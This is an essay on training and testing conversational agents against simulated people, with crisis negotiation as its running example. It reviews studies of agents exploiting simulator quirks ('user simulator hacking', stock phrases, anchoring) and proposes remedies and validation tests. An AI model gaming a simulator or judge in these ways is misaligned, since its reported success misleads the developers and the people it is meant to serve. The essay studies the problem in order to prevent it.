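The designer sees only the middle column, which looks like steady progress. If he has also measured an error of 0.035 per turn on recorded conversations, he would conclude from the tighter formula that a 70-point gap was impossible over 20 turns, since such a gap requires an error of at least 0.058 on at least one turn. The error can be that large once the agent relies on the phrase, because the recordings are of officers who listened, and hardly any of them repeated one sentence throughout a conversation.

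Even a large error matters only if it changes which tactic scores highest. If the phrase succeeded 65 percent of the time in simulation, that rate would still be 45 points too high, but listening would score higher, so training would not favor the phrase. The simulator may also underrate a good tactic. The agent will then drop it, which is a loss but not exploitation.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) lists faults that researchers can build into simulated users, some of which would teach an agent bad habits. One simulated user approves work with errors or missing parts and moves on to the next request. A Ray with this fault would agree to a surrender plan that omits what he should do with the rifle, and an agent would learn to leave that out. Another simulated user stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does, which would make the agent's scores too low but give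 it nothing to exploit.

### A predictable customer and a varied one

The most direct experiment on how a learner exploits a simulator comes from Zeng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Baidu. Their system, LOGIGEN, generates practice tasks for customer-service agents. The agent talks with a simulated customer and changes records in a database, such as travel bookings. A program then compares the final database with the correct one, so the agent can't raise its score by gaming a judge.

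The researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both, and the only difference was its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 1.0, a model picks each word with the probability it has assigned to that word. At 0.1, it nearly always picks the most likely word. For example, if one word has a probability of 60 percent and the only alternative has 40 percent, the model picks the first about 98 percent of the time.

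They then tested both agents at many points in training, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4.1, which neither agent had encountered during training. They report the results as curves without exact numbers, so readers can compare only the shapes.

| Customer in training | Reward in training | Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Test with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable (0.1) | Higher, and rises faster | Stays high | Rises, then falls |
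| Varied (1.0) | Lower | No decline | Steady or rising, and ahead by the end |

On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable customer did best when tested with GPT-4.1 after about 600 to 700 training steps, then got sharply worse. The decline did not show in its training reward. Zeng and colleagues call this "user simulator hacking". They think the agent had learned the response patterns of DeepSeek, the training customer, and phrased its questions in ways that reliably drew favourable answers.

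The fall is the strongest part of the evidence. With further training, the agent lost an ability it had shown with GPT-4.1 after 600 steps, so that training must have replaced a habit that carried over to GPT-4.1 with one that did not. The higher reward alone could mean that a predictable customer is easier to serve.

It is less certain that the new habit was exploitation. Zeng and colleagues do not quote any question that worked on DeepSeek and failed on GPT-4.1. An agent trained on the same few phrasings thousands of times may instead have learned a real skill but be unprepared for a customer who talks differently. Transcripts could settle this. The test also cannot show which simulated customer was more realistic, because it replaced one language model with another and involved no people.

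This finding bears on the paper's main result. LOGIGEN's best agent succeeded in 79.5 percent of tasks on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The same model had played the customer in training, while several rival agents in the comparison faced GPT-4.1 instead. The best agent may have gained only a little from the familiar customer, because it trained at a temperature of 1.0, the setting that held up in the experiment.

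### Opening offers

Hard bargaining is more difficult to classify. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained opened at $10 and got a $70 perfume for $30. Whether this was skill or exploitation of the simulator depends on whether a human seller would have lowered the price as far.

Language models seem unusually easy to sway with an opening number. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model bargain with itself over a car. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty, and each side received random private weights for how much each term mattered to it. In 123 deals over a sedan, the final price correlated strongly with the first price either side proposed but only weakly with how much either side cared about price, even though a buyer who cares intensely about price should end up paying less.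 The agents chose their own opening prices, so the correlation doesn't establish that the first price determined the final one.

The sellers also tended to give the buyer what it wanted most when the researchers told them what that was. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal, this information raised the buyer's average result from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. A shrewd seller would have used it to charge more. A buyer that trained against these sellers could learn to open with a low offer and reveal what it wants most.

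First numbers influence people too, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Liu and colleagues cite research on it from as early as 1974. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that anchoring in simulated price negotiations was consistent with human studies, and that a reasoning model was less susceptible to it. Making a low opening offer is therefore partly an ordinary bargaining skill, though it is unclear how much further such an offer moves a model than a person.

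*LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which gave people and models the same bargaining task, comes closest to an answer. People opened near $230,000, the middle of the range both sides could accept, and settled there. The model buyers all opened at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept, and GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini also tended to settle near their opening price. People may have settled in the middle because the opening offer anchored them or because both sides thought the middle was fair. Since people opened in the middle on average, the comparison does not show whether a human seller would have followed an extreme offer down or ended the conversation.

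Some of the model sellers in that study also revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions, so an agent in training would learn to ask for it.

Extreme offers may work less well on people. Online workers who bargained with the agents built by Lewis and colleagues often preferred no deal to giving in. Liu and colleagues blocked sales below the seller's cost, and they argue that this forced the buyer to rely on genuine persuasion. But the block doesn't stop the seller from giving up nearly all its profit because the buyer's first offer was low. Making the seller more random might not help either. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), leading models that negotiated with copies of themselves showed strong anchoring at temperatures of both 0 and 1, and if anything the anchoring increased with temperature.

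### Cooks who know only each other

Researchers had already found that agents adapt too closely to their training partners in a game without conversation. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it, and both earn 20 points for each serving. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, and others with a model that had learned to imitate people from part of the roughly 16 recordings of human pairs in each kitchen.

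The agents that had practised with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but their scores dropped drastically when Carroll and colleagues paired them with a second imitation model, built from recordings the researchers had set aside. They struggled to match even a program that imitated people.

Specific habits caused the drop. In one kitchen, the agents had learned to use only the upper pot, and stood waiting for a partner to collect soup from it while the partner was filling the lower one. In another, they would only walk round the counter in one direction and kept bumping into anyone who came the other way. The agents lost no points from these habits when paired with a copy that shared them.

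Sixty online workers then played with the agents. Those paired with an agent trained on the imitation model scored higher in three of the five kitchens, and about as high as with the best alternative in the other two. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned the agents' odd habits and adapted to them, which the imitation model could not do. The players had several minutes to learn, for example, that a partner always turns right, but a man in a siege may not give a negotiator that long and has less reason to make the effort.

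This fault is milder than the stock phrase, because the agents relied on their partners' habits without taking advantage of any generosity. But it arises in the same way, and the study also explains why it doesn't show in some games. In chess or Go, a human opponent who departs from what the agent expects has usually made a mistake, and the agent gains. When the two sides need each other, both lose if one does something the other didn't expect. In the paper's example, an agent counts on its partner to make the best choice, expects 8 points and gets 1. Crisis negotiation is more like the kitchen task than like chess, since the officer succeeds only if the subject also does his part.

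Training with an imitation model does not fully prevent exploitation either. Carroll and colleagues warn that such a model becomes unreliable in situations its recordings don't cover, and that reinforcement learning will exploit this. In the two kitchens where the imitation model was poor, agents trained with it did less well.

### What trainees pick up

People can also learn how a simulator tends to respond. An officer who notices that the Arlington trainer's success phrases lift the subject's mood may start to collect them. Learners can also drop behaviour that gets no response. Novice counsellors without feedback showed less and less empathy to simulated patients who did not react to it.

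A trainee can notice that a tactic is working before the conversation ends. Ray's voice softens as soon as his agitation drops, so an officer could discover a useful phrase in one evening and tell the rest of the class the next morning. A trainee who judged only by endings would need about 60 conversations with each tactic to notice reliably that one succeeds 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent, and a trainee in Nashville gets only about 60 practice calls in all.

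A learner can also learn how the exercise is supposed to end. Hanson (2026) argues in a police trade press article, *Why Realistic Police Training Can Still Produce Predictable Decisions*, that scenarios with predictable outcomes may teach officers to anticipate a threat instead of assessing the situation. In *Getting Inside the OODA Loop Means Challenging Officers' Expectations* (2026; OODA stands for "observe, orient, decide, act"), he writes that officers learn to disrupt an adversary's decisions, but that training less often tests whether they can adapt when their own expectations turn out wrong.

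These arguments rest on experience, not studies, and Hanson writes about scenario training in general, but they apply easily to simulated counterparts. If every subject in the exercises reaches for a gun after the third refusal, officers will start to expect it. They may also stop listening shortly before the twentieth minute if that is when every subject surrenders. Expecting a gun could do the most harm, because an officer may act before the subject has done anything.

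A trainee can compare Ray with people he knows, and he may well suspect that a phrase that calms Ray every time would annoy his own brother. This comparison protects him less when the simulated subject is unlike anyone he knows, which is often the reason for the simulation.

### When a high score is not exploitation

Tactics that work on people may also win in simulation. Listening succeeds 70 percent of the time with the simulated Ray, and if no stock phrase did better, training would produce a good listener. Dann and colleagues' claim that a learning algorithm will "inevitably" exploit a simulator's tiniest inaccuracies is too strong as a prediction about conversation, since their experiments concern the control of movement. An agent can only learn from what it happens to try, and a language model may never try the odd sentence that would make Ray surrender. If training penalizes drifting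 from the original model, the agent is even less likely to find that sentence.

Some results support this more hopeful view. Liu's buyer also did better than untrained buyers when negotiating with GPT-5.4, a seller it had not trained against. The cooking agents that trained with a crude imitation of people got better at working with people. Exploitation therefore has to be demonstrated in each case, and a gap between results in simulation and results with people is not enough to demonstrate it. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time in simulation and 70 percent with people has learned something valuable if it succeeded only 58 percent of the time with people before training.

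Exploitation is the likely explanation when training raises an agent's score against the simulator but lowers its score against people, and the transcripts show a tactic that works on the simulator but that people resist. The negotiation agents from 2017 come closest to this pattern. Reinforcement learning raised their score against the imitation model but, if anything, lowered it against people, who often refused a deal when the agents kept rephrasing the same demand.

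Few later studies of negotiating agents include people. Phan and colleagues mention one study of AI assistants that varied the simulator used in training and then tested the resulting assistants with 283 people. Nobody has published such a test for crisis negotiation. If an agent gets the simulated person to surrender nine times out of ten, its designer cannot yet tell whether it has learned to listen or has found a phrase that works on the simulator.

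## Making simulators more faithful and testing transfer to real people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the study with 283 people, is the most direct test so far of whether the choice of simulator affects how an agent does with people. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with the same method and scoring, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. The assistants helped with everyday requests such as writing and editing. These tasks are very different from crisis negotiation, but nobody seems to have run such a comparison on anything closer to it.

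### One assistant, several practice partners

The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each copy was trained with GRPO on roughly 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns, and two LLM judges scored every conversation for helpfulness. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model played the user in four versions. In the simplest, it received the user's goal and an instruction to act like a person who makes mistakes and avoids effort. In the second, the opening message came from a real user. The third added personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the fourth, Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the users' side of 268,636 real conversations from WildChat, a public archive of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

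The 283 participants, recruited online, worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from there. They compared the untrained assistant with two trained ones, one trained with the simplest role-playing simulator and the other with the fine-tuned simulator.

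People chose the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator over the untrained one 50.6 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The training therefore made no difference that people could detect, although the assistant's score with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1 percent of the time over the untrained one and 57.3 percent of the time over the one trained with the role-playing simulator, both with a margin of 3.8 points.

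These margins reflect differences between participants and conversations, but not between training runs. Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so a second run might give somewhat different numbers.

Personas and model size were too expensive to test on people, so Suh and colleagues tested them on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests. Each request has a checklist of about 11 items that a good reply should satisfy. One assistant beats another on a request if LLM judges find that it satisfied more items.

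| Practice partner | Checklist items satisfied | Wins over untrained, WildBench | Wins over untrained, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | | |
| Role-playing, simplest version | 53.6% | 55.4% ± 2.7 | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% ± 2.7 | not tested |
| Role-playing, real opening and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% ± 2.7 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% ± 2.6 | 58.1% ± 3.8 |

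The real opening message helped more than the personas did. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0 percent of head-to-head comparisons against the one trained with only real openings, which could easily be chance. WildBench is also somewhat biased towards the fine-tuned simulator, because its requests come from the same archive as the fine-tuning data. The participants didn't come from that archive, so their smaller preference is the better evidence.

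Larger simulators produced better assistants more clearly when the simulators had been fine-tuned on data from people. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 percent of the items, respectively. Among simulators that role-played personas, two newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters led to 57.5 and 59.2 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the original model. Suh and colleagues conclude that size does not help role-playing simulators. That is slightly too strong, since the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player won 53.3 percent (± 2.7) of comparisons against the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter role-player. But even the assistant trained with the largest role-player did no better than the one trained with the smallest fine-tuned simulator.

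### Meeting an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues then paired the assistants with simulators that had not been used to train them. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later conversations with newer OpenAI models. The same judges as in training gave the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
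|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator did at least as well with the role-players as the assistants trained with those role-players. But the assistant trained with the simplest role-player fell about 10 points behind with either fine-tuned simulator. The gap between assistants also grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, whereas with a role-player it stayed about the same. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned simulator is vague and withholds information, so an assistant that can handle it can easily handle a clear, cooperative user.

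This test ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but it exaggerated the benefit of training. Practice with the simplest role-player appeared to add 12 points when measured with either fine-tuned simulator, but people saw no benefit. The tasks differed, and the assistant may also have learned to please the judges, which would raise its score whoever it talked to.

### From writing help to a siege

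For crisis training, the study is mainly a warning. Practice with a model prompted to play a user can fail to help real people who want a blog post, so an agent's success with a model prompted to play Ray is weak evidence that the agent would succeed with a real barricaded man. The study also shows that the simulator alone can cause the failure, since everything else about the training was the same.

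The size of the effect may be quite different in a crisis. The participants wanted help, had chosen their own topic and lost nothing if a reply was poor. They also judged which reply they preferred, while a negotiator has to bring about an outcome the subject may be resisting. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on messages from people who, like the participants, were typing requests to an AI, but police recordings contain people talking to human officers. A simulator trained on those recordings would suit officers in training, but it could be wrong about how people react when they realise they are talking to a machine.

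The study does not demonstrate simulator exploitation either. The assistant trained with the role-player did no worse with people than before its training, so the training did not help, but it apparently did not teach the assistant a habit that people disliked. People tried only the assistant trained with the simplest role-player. A carefully built Ray, with private facts and coded rules for his agitation and surrender, might be a much better practice partner than a model told to be a bit lazy.

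### Fine-tuning on human records

Fine-tuning moves the counterpart's replies towards what people said in similar situations, so the agent learns from more realistic consequences. Suh and colleagues used the method from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains a model to write the user's side of a conversation from a summary of what the user wants. Designers can then steer the trained model by changing the summary. For example, a simulator trained this way on siege recordings could be given Ray's brief instead of a summary of what a real man wanted.

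*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with smaller models and found much less difference between the two kinds of simulator. The untrained assistant satisfied 28.8 percent of the WildBench items. Practice with a role-playing simulator raised this to 39.8 percent, and practice with a fine-tuned one to 40.6 percent. The role-player started from real opening messages, which may explain part of its success. In another version, the fine-tuned simulator privately rated the assistant before each reply, and these ratings replaced the outside judge as the reward. The assistant then satisfied 41.4 percent of the items, and the computation required fell by more than half. The drawback for crisis training is that if one model produces both Ray's replies and the reward, an agent that finds a quirk in it may get both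 more favorable replies and a higher reward.

Phan and colleagues fine-tuned a more recent simulator on human conversations and people's notes on why they sent their messages. They then trained it to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as gradually changing the requirements. In a test with nine unfamiliar simulators and no human participants, agents that had practised with this simulator scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for agents that had practised with GPT-5.5. They scored higher with all nine.

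Human records may also be useful without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant by having it write single replies to real conversations from the archive, with the judges scoring each reply. On WildBench, this assistant scored about the same as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator and beat all those trained with role-players. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations. In full conversations with simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the one trained without a simulator. A department with good recordings could try the cheaper, single-reply method first, but it can't teach an agent to ask a question now that will help twenty minutes later.

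A fine-tuned simulator still has to extrapolate when the agent says things unlike those in the records, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could exploit this. Their simulator also tended to repeat its previous message, so a program had to detect the repeats and request a new message.

### More random and more varied counterparts

A designer with few recordings can at least make the counterpart less predictable. If Ray answers the same sentence in several ways, a phrase that depends on one answer will fail more often, so training will favour it less. The agent that Zeng and colleagues trained with a higher temperature held up better with an unfamiliar customer, but they call this an initial step and suggest adding interruptions, personas and other models. Temperature only varies which likely reply the model gives. If the model gives hanging up almost no probability, Ray will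 rarely do it at any sensible temperature.

Personas instead vary the kind of person being simulated. This creates a problem for GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same scenario. If the agent faces a furious Ray in one attempt and a tired Ray in another, the second attempt may score higher only because that Ray was easier, but GRPO would attribute the higher score to what the agent said. Suh and colleagues therefore used the same persona for every attempt in a group and varied it between groups.

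*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to fit personas to human records without retraining the simulator. A program writes ten personas for each customer-service task, and a language model repeatedly revises the program. A revision scores well if a classifier labels the resulting conversations as human and the ten personas cover the range of behaviour in recorded human conversations. Without the second condition, the program could score well by writing the same convincing persona ten times. The successful personas contain instructions about behaviour, such as answering only one question at a time, and hardly resemble character sketches.

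Sixteen people then judged 87 conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the customers with these personas to be human 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for real people and 46.5 percent for the ordinary simulated customers. The distributions of measured features, such as message length, overlapped with the human distributions by an average of 79 percent for the customers with these personas and 56 percent for the ordinary ones. This corresponds to a total variation, the measure used in the simulation lemma, of 0.21 instead of 0.44, though for features of whole conversations rather than single replies.

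The researchers also tested what an agent gains from such variety. They fine-tuned one copy of an agent on its successful conversations with ordinary simulated customers and another on a mixture that included conversations with the varied customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the first copy completed 29.5 percent of the tasks and the second 36.4 percent. The abstract reports this as a 23 percent improvement, which is relative; the difference is 7 percentage points. If each copy had about half of the chats, a simple comparison of the two rates would not rule out chance. The fall in unwanted actions, from 18.6 to 10.2 percent, is somewhat more convincing. Participants also saw on-screen suggestions for what to say next, so they were not behaving quite freely.

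The source of the personas seems to matter. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), simulated programmers with personas from a general collection all behaved in much the same way, while traits drawn from real users' conversations brought the simulated group closer to the real one. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) likewise preserved more of the real variety by learning a description of each user from data. A designer who invents twenty subjects without such data may therefore end up with twenty that behave alike. Some habits, such as flattering the assistant, are also hard to remove. *PRISM-X* (2026) rated this flattery on a ten-point scale, and simulated users averaged 3.41 while real users averaged 1.18.

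### Several underlying models

Another remedy is to have different language models take turns playing Ray. Suppose a stock phrase brings him out 90 percent of the time when one model plays him, but only 20 percent of the time with each of three others. The phrase then works 37.5 percent of the time on average, so if patient listening works 70 percent of the time with all four, training will favour listening.

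Models differ enough for this to matter. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gave six models the same personas and instructions, and their strictness varied markedly. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the untrained agents hardly ever got an offer accepted. The researchers' training method improved the agents' results with all six models. But this tested the agents on several models after training, and Zeng and colleagues leave training with a mixture to future work, so there is little direct evidence that a mixture prevents exploitation.

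Rotating the models could fail in two ways. If the agent can tell from Ray's first few sentences which model is playing him, it can use the stock phrase only with the model it works on, and averaging across models no longer protects against exploitation. The models may also share the same error, as those in Zerhoudi's survey comparison often did. If every model lets Ray calm down too easily, rotating them will not help, and their differences in strictness will not show which is closest to a real man.

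### Keeping the simulator aligned with people

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, fine-tune the simulator first and then train the agent against it. They support this with a limit on the gap between real and simulated results:

gap ≤ R × [H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1)]

R is the largest reward for one turn, H is the number of turns, and each δ is the simulator's error at a turn, measured as twice the total variation. An early error counts more because it can affect every later turn. If the error is the same throughout, the limit grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, because it allows for a reward at every turn. In a siege, and in the researchers' experiments, the agent gets one reward at the end, so the tighter limit from the simulation lemma applies.

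The experiments used two tasks, editing a document with a user and tutoring a student in mathematics. The agent was the same small Gemma model throughout. The table gives the final document's overlap with a reference text (BLEU) and the share of mathematics problems that ended with the right answer.

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| On fixed conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
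| With a role-playing simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

In editing, the agent trained with the role-playing simulator did worse than an untrained one, and calibrating the simulator removed this harm. Wang and colleagues explain that uncalibrated simulators tend to accept bad edits or give away the answer, which an agent can learn to rely on. In mathematics, calibration added 2.2 points, less than the variation between repeated tests of the agent trained with the role-playing simulator.

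However, the "human" data in these experiments came from a language model. Wang and colleagues write of aligning the simulator with real human behaviour, but Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, played the user in both the calibration conversations and the tests. It also judged the mathematics answers. The results therefore show that an agent does better with a certain user if its practice partner has learned to imitate that user. The same may hold for people, but none took part in the experiments.

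The calibration also happened only once, before the agent started to learn. Continual alignment would repeat it during training. The designer would collect human answers to the new things the agent says, retrain the simulator on them, and resume. If the agent had begun to validate Ray's anger twelve times in a row, the simulator would learn from people's irritation at the twelfth validation. Suh and colleagues propose such a cycle but did not test it, and they note that it brings back the cost of collecting human data, which simulation was meant to avoid. *DIAL* (2025) does retrain its simulator repeatedly, against a discriminator like VicSim's, but a discriminator can't supply human answers to lines that no human has heard. *DIAL* also checks the simulator against the rates of problems in 14 configurations of a chatbot, a sensible test because a good simulator should reveal which agents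 are worse.

An easier approach is to start each practice conversation from the middle of a real recording and simulate only the next few turns. At an error of 0.035 per turn, the tighter limit on the gap is 51 points after twenty turns but only 10 points after three. But the agent then learns little about strategies that take an hour, and the designer needs a way to score a conversation that ends with Ray still in the house.

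For crises, actors or off-duty negotiators would have to answer the agent's new lines. Their answers would probably show when the agent was using a silly stock phrase, but they would also bring the faults of role-play into the simulator.

### Too few recordings, and the wrong ones

Most of these remedies need recordings, and very few recordings of crisis negotiations are available. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on more than 250,000 conversations, while Webster had tapes from 15 negotiators. Even if every agency that reports to the FBI's database also supplied a recording, researchers would gain only about 200 a year. A narrow task may need far fewer conversations than an everyday assistant does. Wang and colleagues calibrated their simulated mathematics student on only 1,860, but those were short, similar and free of noise. A siege recording can provide hundreds of replies but only one example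 of how a siege ends.

Privacy concerns make the shortage worse. A man on such a recording may talk about his illness, his marriage and his wish to die, and a neighbour could recognise him from the story even with all names removed. He did not agree to be recorded and may no longer be alive to give consent. A fine-tuned model can also repeat passages from its training data, so sharing the model may expose the conversation. The safest arrangement is probably for a police agency to keep both the recordings and the model, and to let outside researchers submit tests and receive only scores. The agency wouldn't need a data centre, since the models that Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned were small enough for a headset. New exercises with volunteers who consent in advance avoid most of these problems, but the distress is acted.

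Easily available recordings are a biased sample, because a standoff that ends quietly after ten minutes attracts few viewers. Agencies may publish their successes, and court cases may make disasters public. A simulator trained on such material could make violence too common and subjects too talkative, and training it on more of the same videos would make its predictions more confident without correcting these errors.

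Weighting can correct part of the bias. If 80 percent of the incidents in a complete register end peacefully but only 50 percent of the recorded ones do, each peaceful recording should count 1.6 times and each of the others 0.4 times. This works only for features that the register includes, and it assumes that the recorded peaceful incidents resemble the unrecorded ones. A better sample would cover every incident that one agency handled over several years, including the dull ones. Even that sample might miss how incidents begin, because recording may start only when a negotiator arrives, after part of the dangerous first 45 minutes that Miller describes has passed.

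### Checking a simulator when the event cannot be repeated

Designers can test whether a simulator predicts sieges it has not learned from, though they can't replay a siege to see how the man inside would have responded to a different sentence. They set aside some recordings, stop each one at many points, and have the simulator produce a hundred replies at each point. They then compare the replies with what the man did next, such as refusing, asking a question, making a threat or hanging up, which matters more than his exact words. If the simulator hung up in 10 of its 100 replies at each point in a group, the real men should have hung up at about one in ten of those points.

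Naous and colleagues ran a test of this type on 4,000 conversations kept out of training. They checked whether simulated users objected to the assistant's answers at the same points as the real users. They measured this with an F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented objections. A Gemma model with 12 billion parameters scored 67.1 with a prompt alone and 74.4 after fine-tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the timing of objections better, scoring 79.0 without any fine-tuning, but its wording was less like people's than the fine-tuned model's. Gemini had also labelled the real reactions and judged the simulated ones, which may have raised its score.

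The test recordings must come from different incidents, and preferably different subjects, than the training recordings. Suh and colleagues took this precaution by putting all of a user's conversations in either the training set or the test set. Famous sieges are unsuitable because a language model may have read about them. A simulator that passes can predict how people respond to the kinds of things officers say in the recordings, but it may still be wrong about how they would respond to something no officer has tried. The test is also an imprecise check on how incidents end. If 5 of 50 test incidents ended in violence, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent.

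Experienced negotiators can check for differences that word counts don't measure. They would listen to excerpts from real and simulated conversations and say which are real. The same voices would read all the excerpts, so that background noise doesn't give the real ones away. The real excerpts are needed for comparison because the judges in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* identified even real people as human only 80 percent of the time. If negotiators are only guessing, the test needs about 620 independent judgments to have an 80 percent chance of showing that they are right less than 55 percent of the time. Thirty-one negotiators judging 20 excerpts each would be enough.

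Passing this test would mean that the simulated subject sounds right to people who have heard real ones, but not that he reacts correctly. Negotiators learn the stairway in training, so a subject who softens after an emotional label may sound real to them because he behaves as their instructors said he would.

Researchers can also test the simulator with people whose skill is already known, as Van Hasselt and colleagues did with their role-play test in 2005. If novices get Ray to come out as often as experts do, the simulation is probably rewarding the wrong things. If the experts do better, the result is encouraging but partly circular, since Ray's designer and the experts may have learned from the same manual.

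Testing a trained agent on unfamiliar simulators is the easiest check, and a failure is more informative than a pass. If the agent succeeds when one model plays Ray but fails when another does, it has learned something narrow. Success with every model shows that the agent has not simply adapted to one of them, but it may still rely on a weakness they share. The 12-point gain that people could not see in the study by Suh and colleagues is a good reason for caution. Scoring by a program, or at least by judges that played no part in the training, would remove one source of false gains. Adding a fine-tuned simulator makes for a harder and more useful test than adding a fifth role-player, and simulators' results on the User-Sim Index and the plausibility screen can help designers rule out bad candidates.

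Live exercises with actors come closest to the real event. An actor plays the subject opposite an untrained agent, a trained agent or an officer, in random order and without knowing which. The actor should receive a history, some private facts and something to hold out for, but no rule that he must soften when the negotiator listens well. The confederate in Rehearsal's experiment had such a rule. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the surrender rate from 50 to 70 percent, a designer needs about 90 exercises with each version of the agent. At an hour each, that is 180 hours of acting, which is expensive but possible.

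An agent that passes an exercise with a human actor can deal with people who get bored, misunderstand a sentence, take offence or go silent. It has also shown that its success does not depend on a quirk of language models. But the actor knows he is in no danger, and no exercise can show whether the same words would work on a man who believes the police will shoot him when he opens the door.
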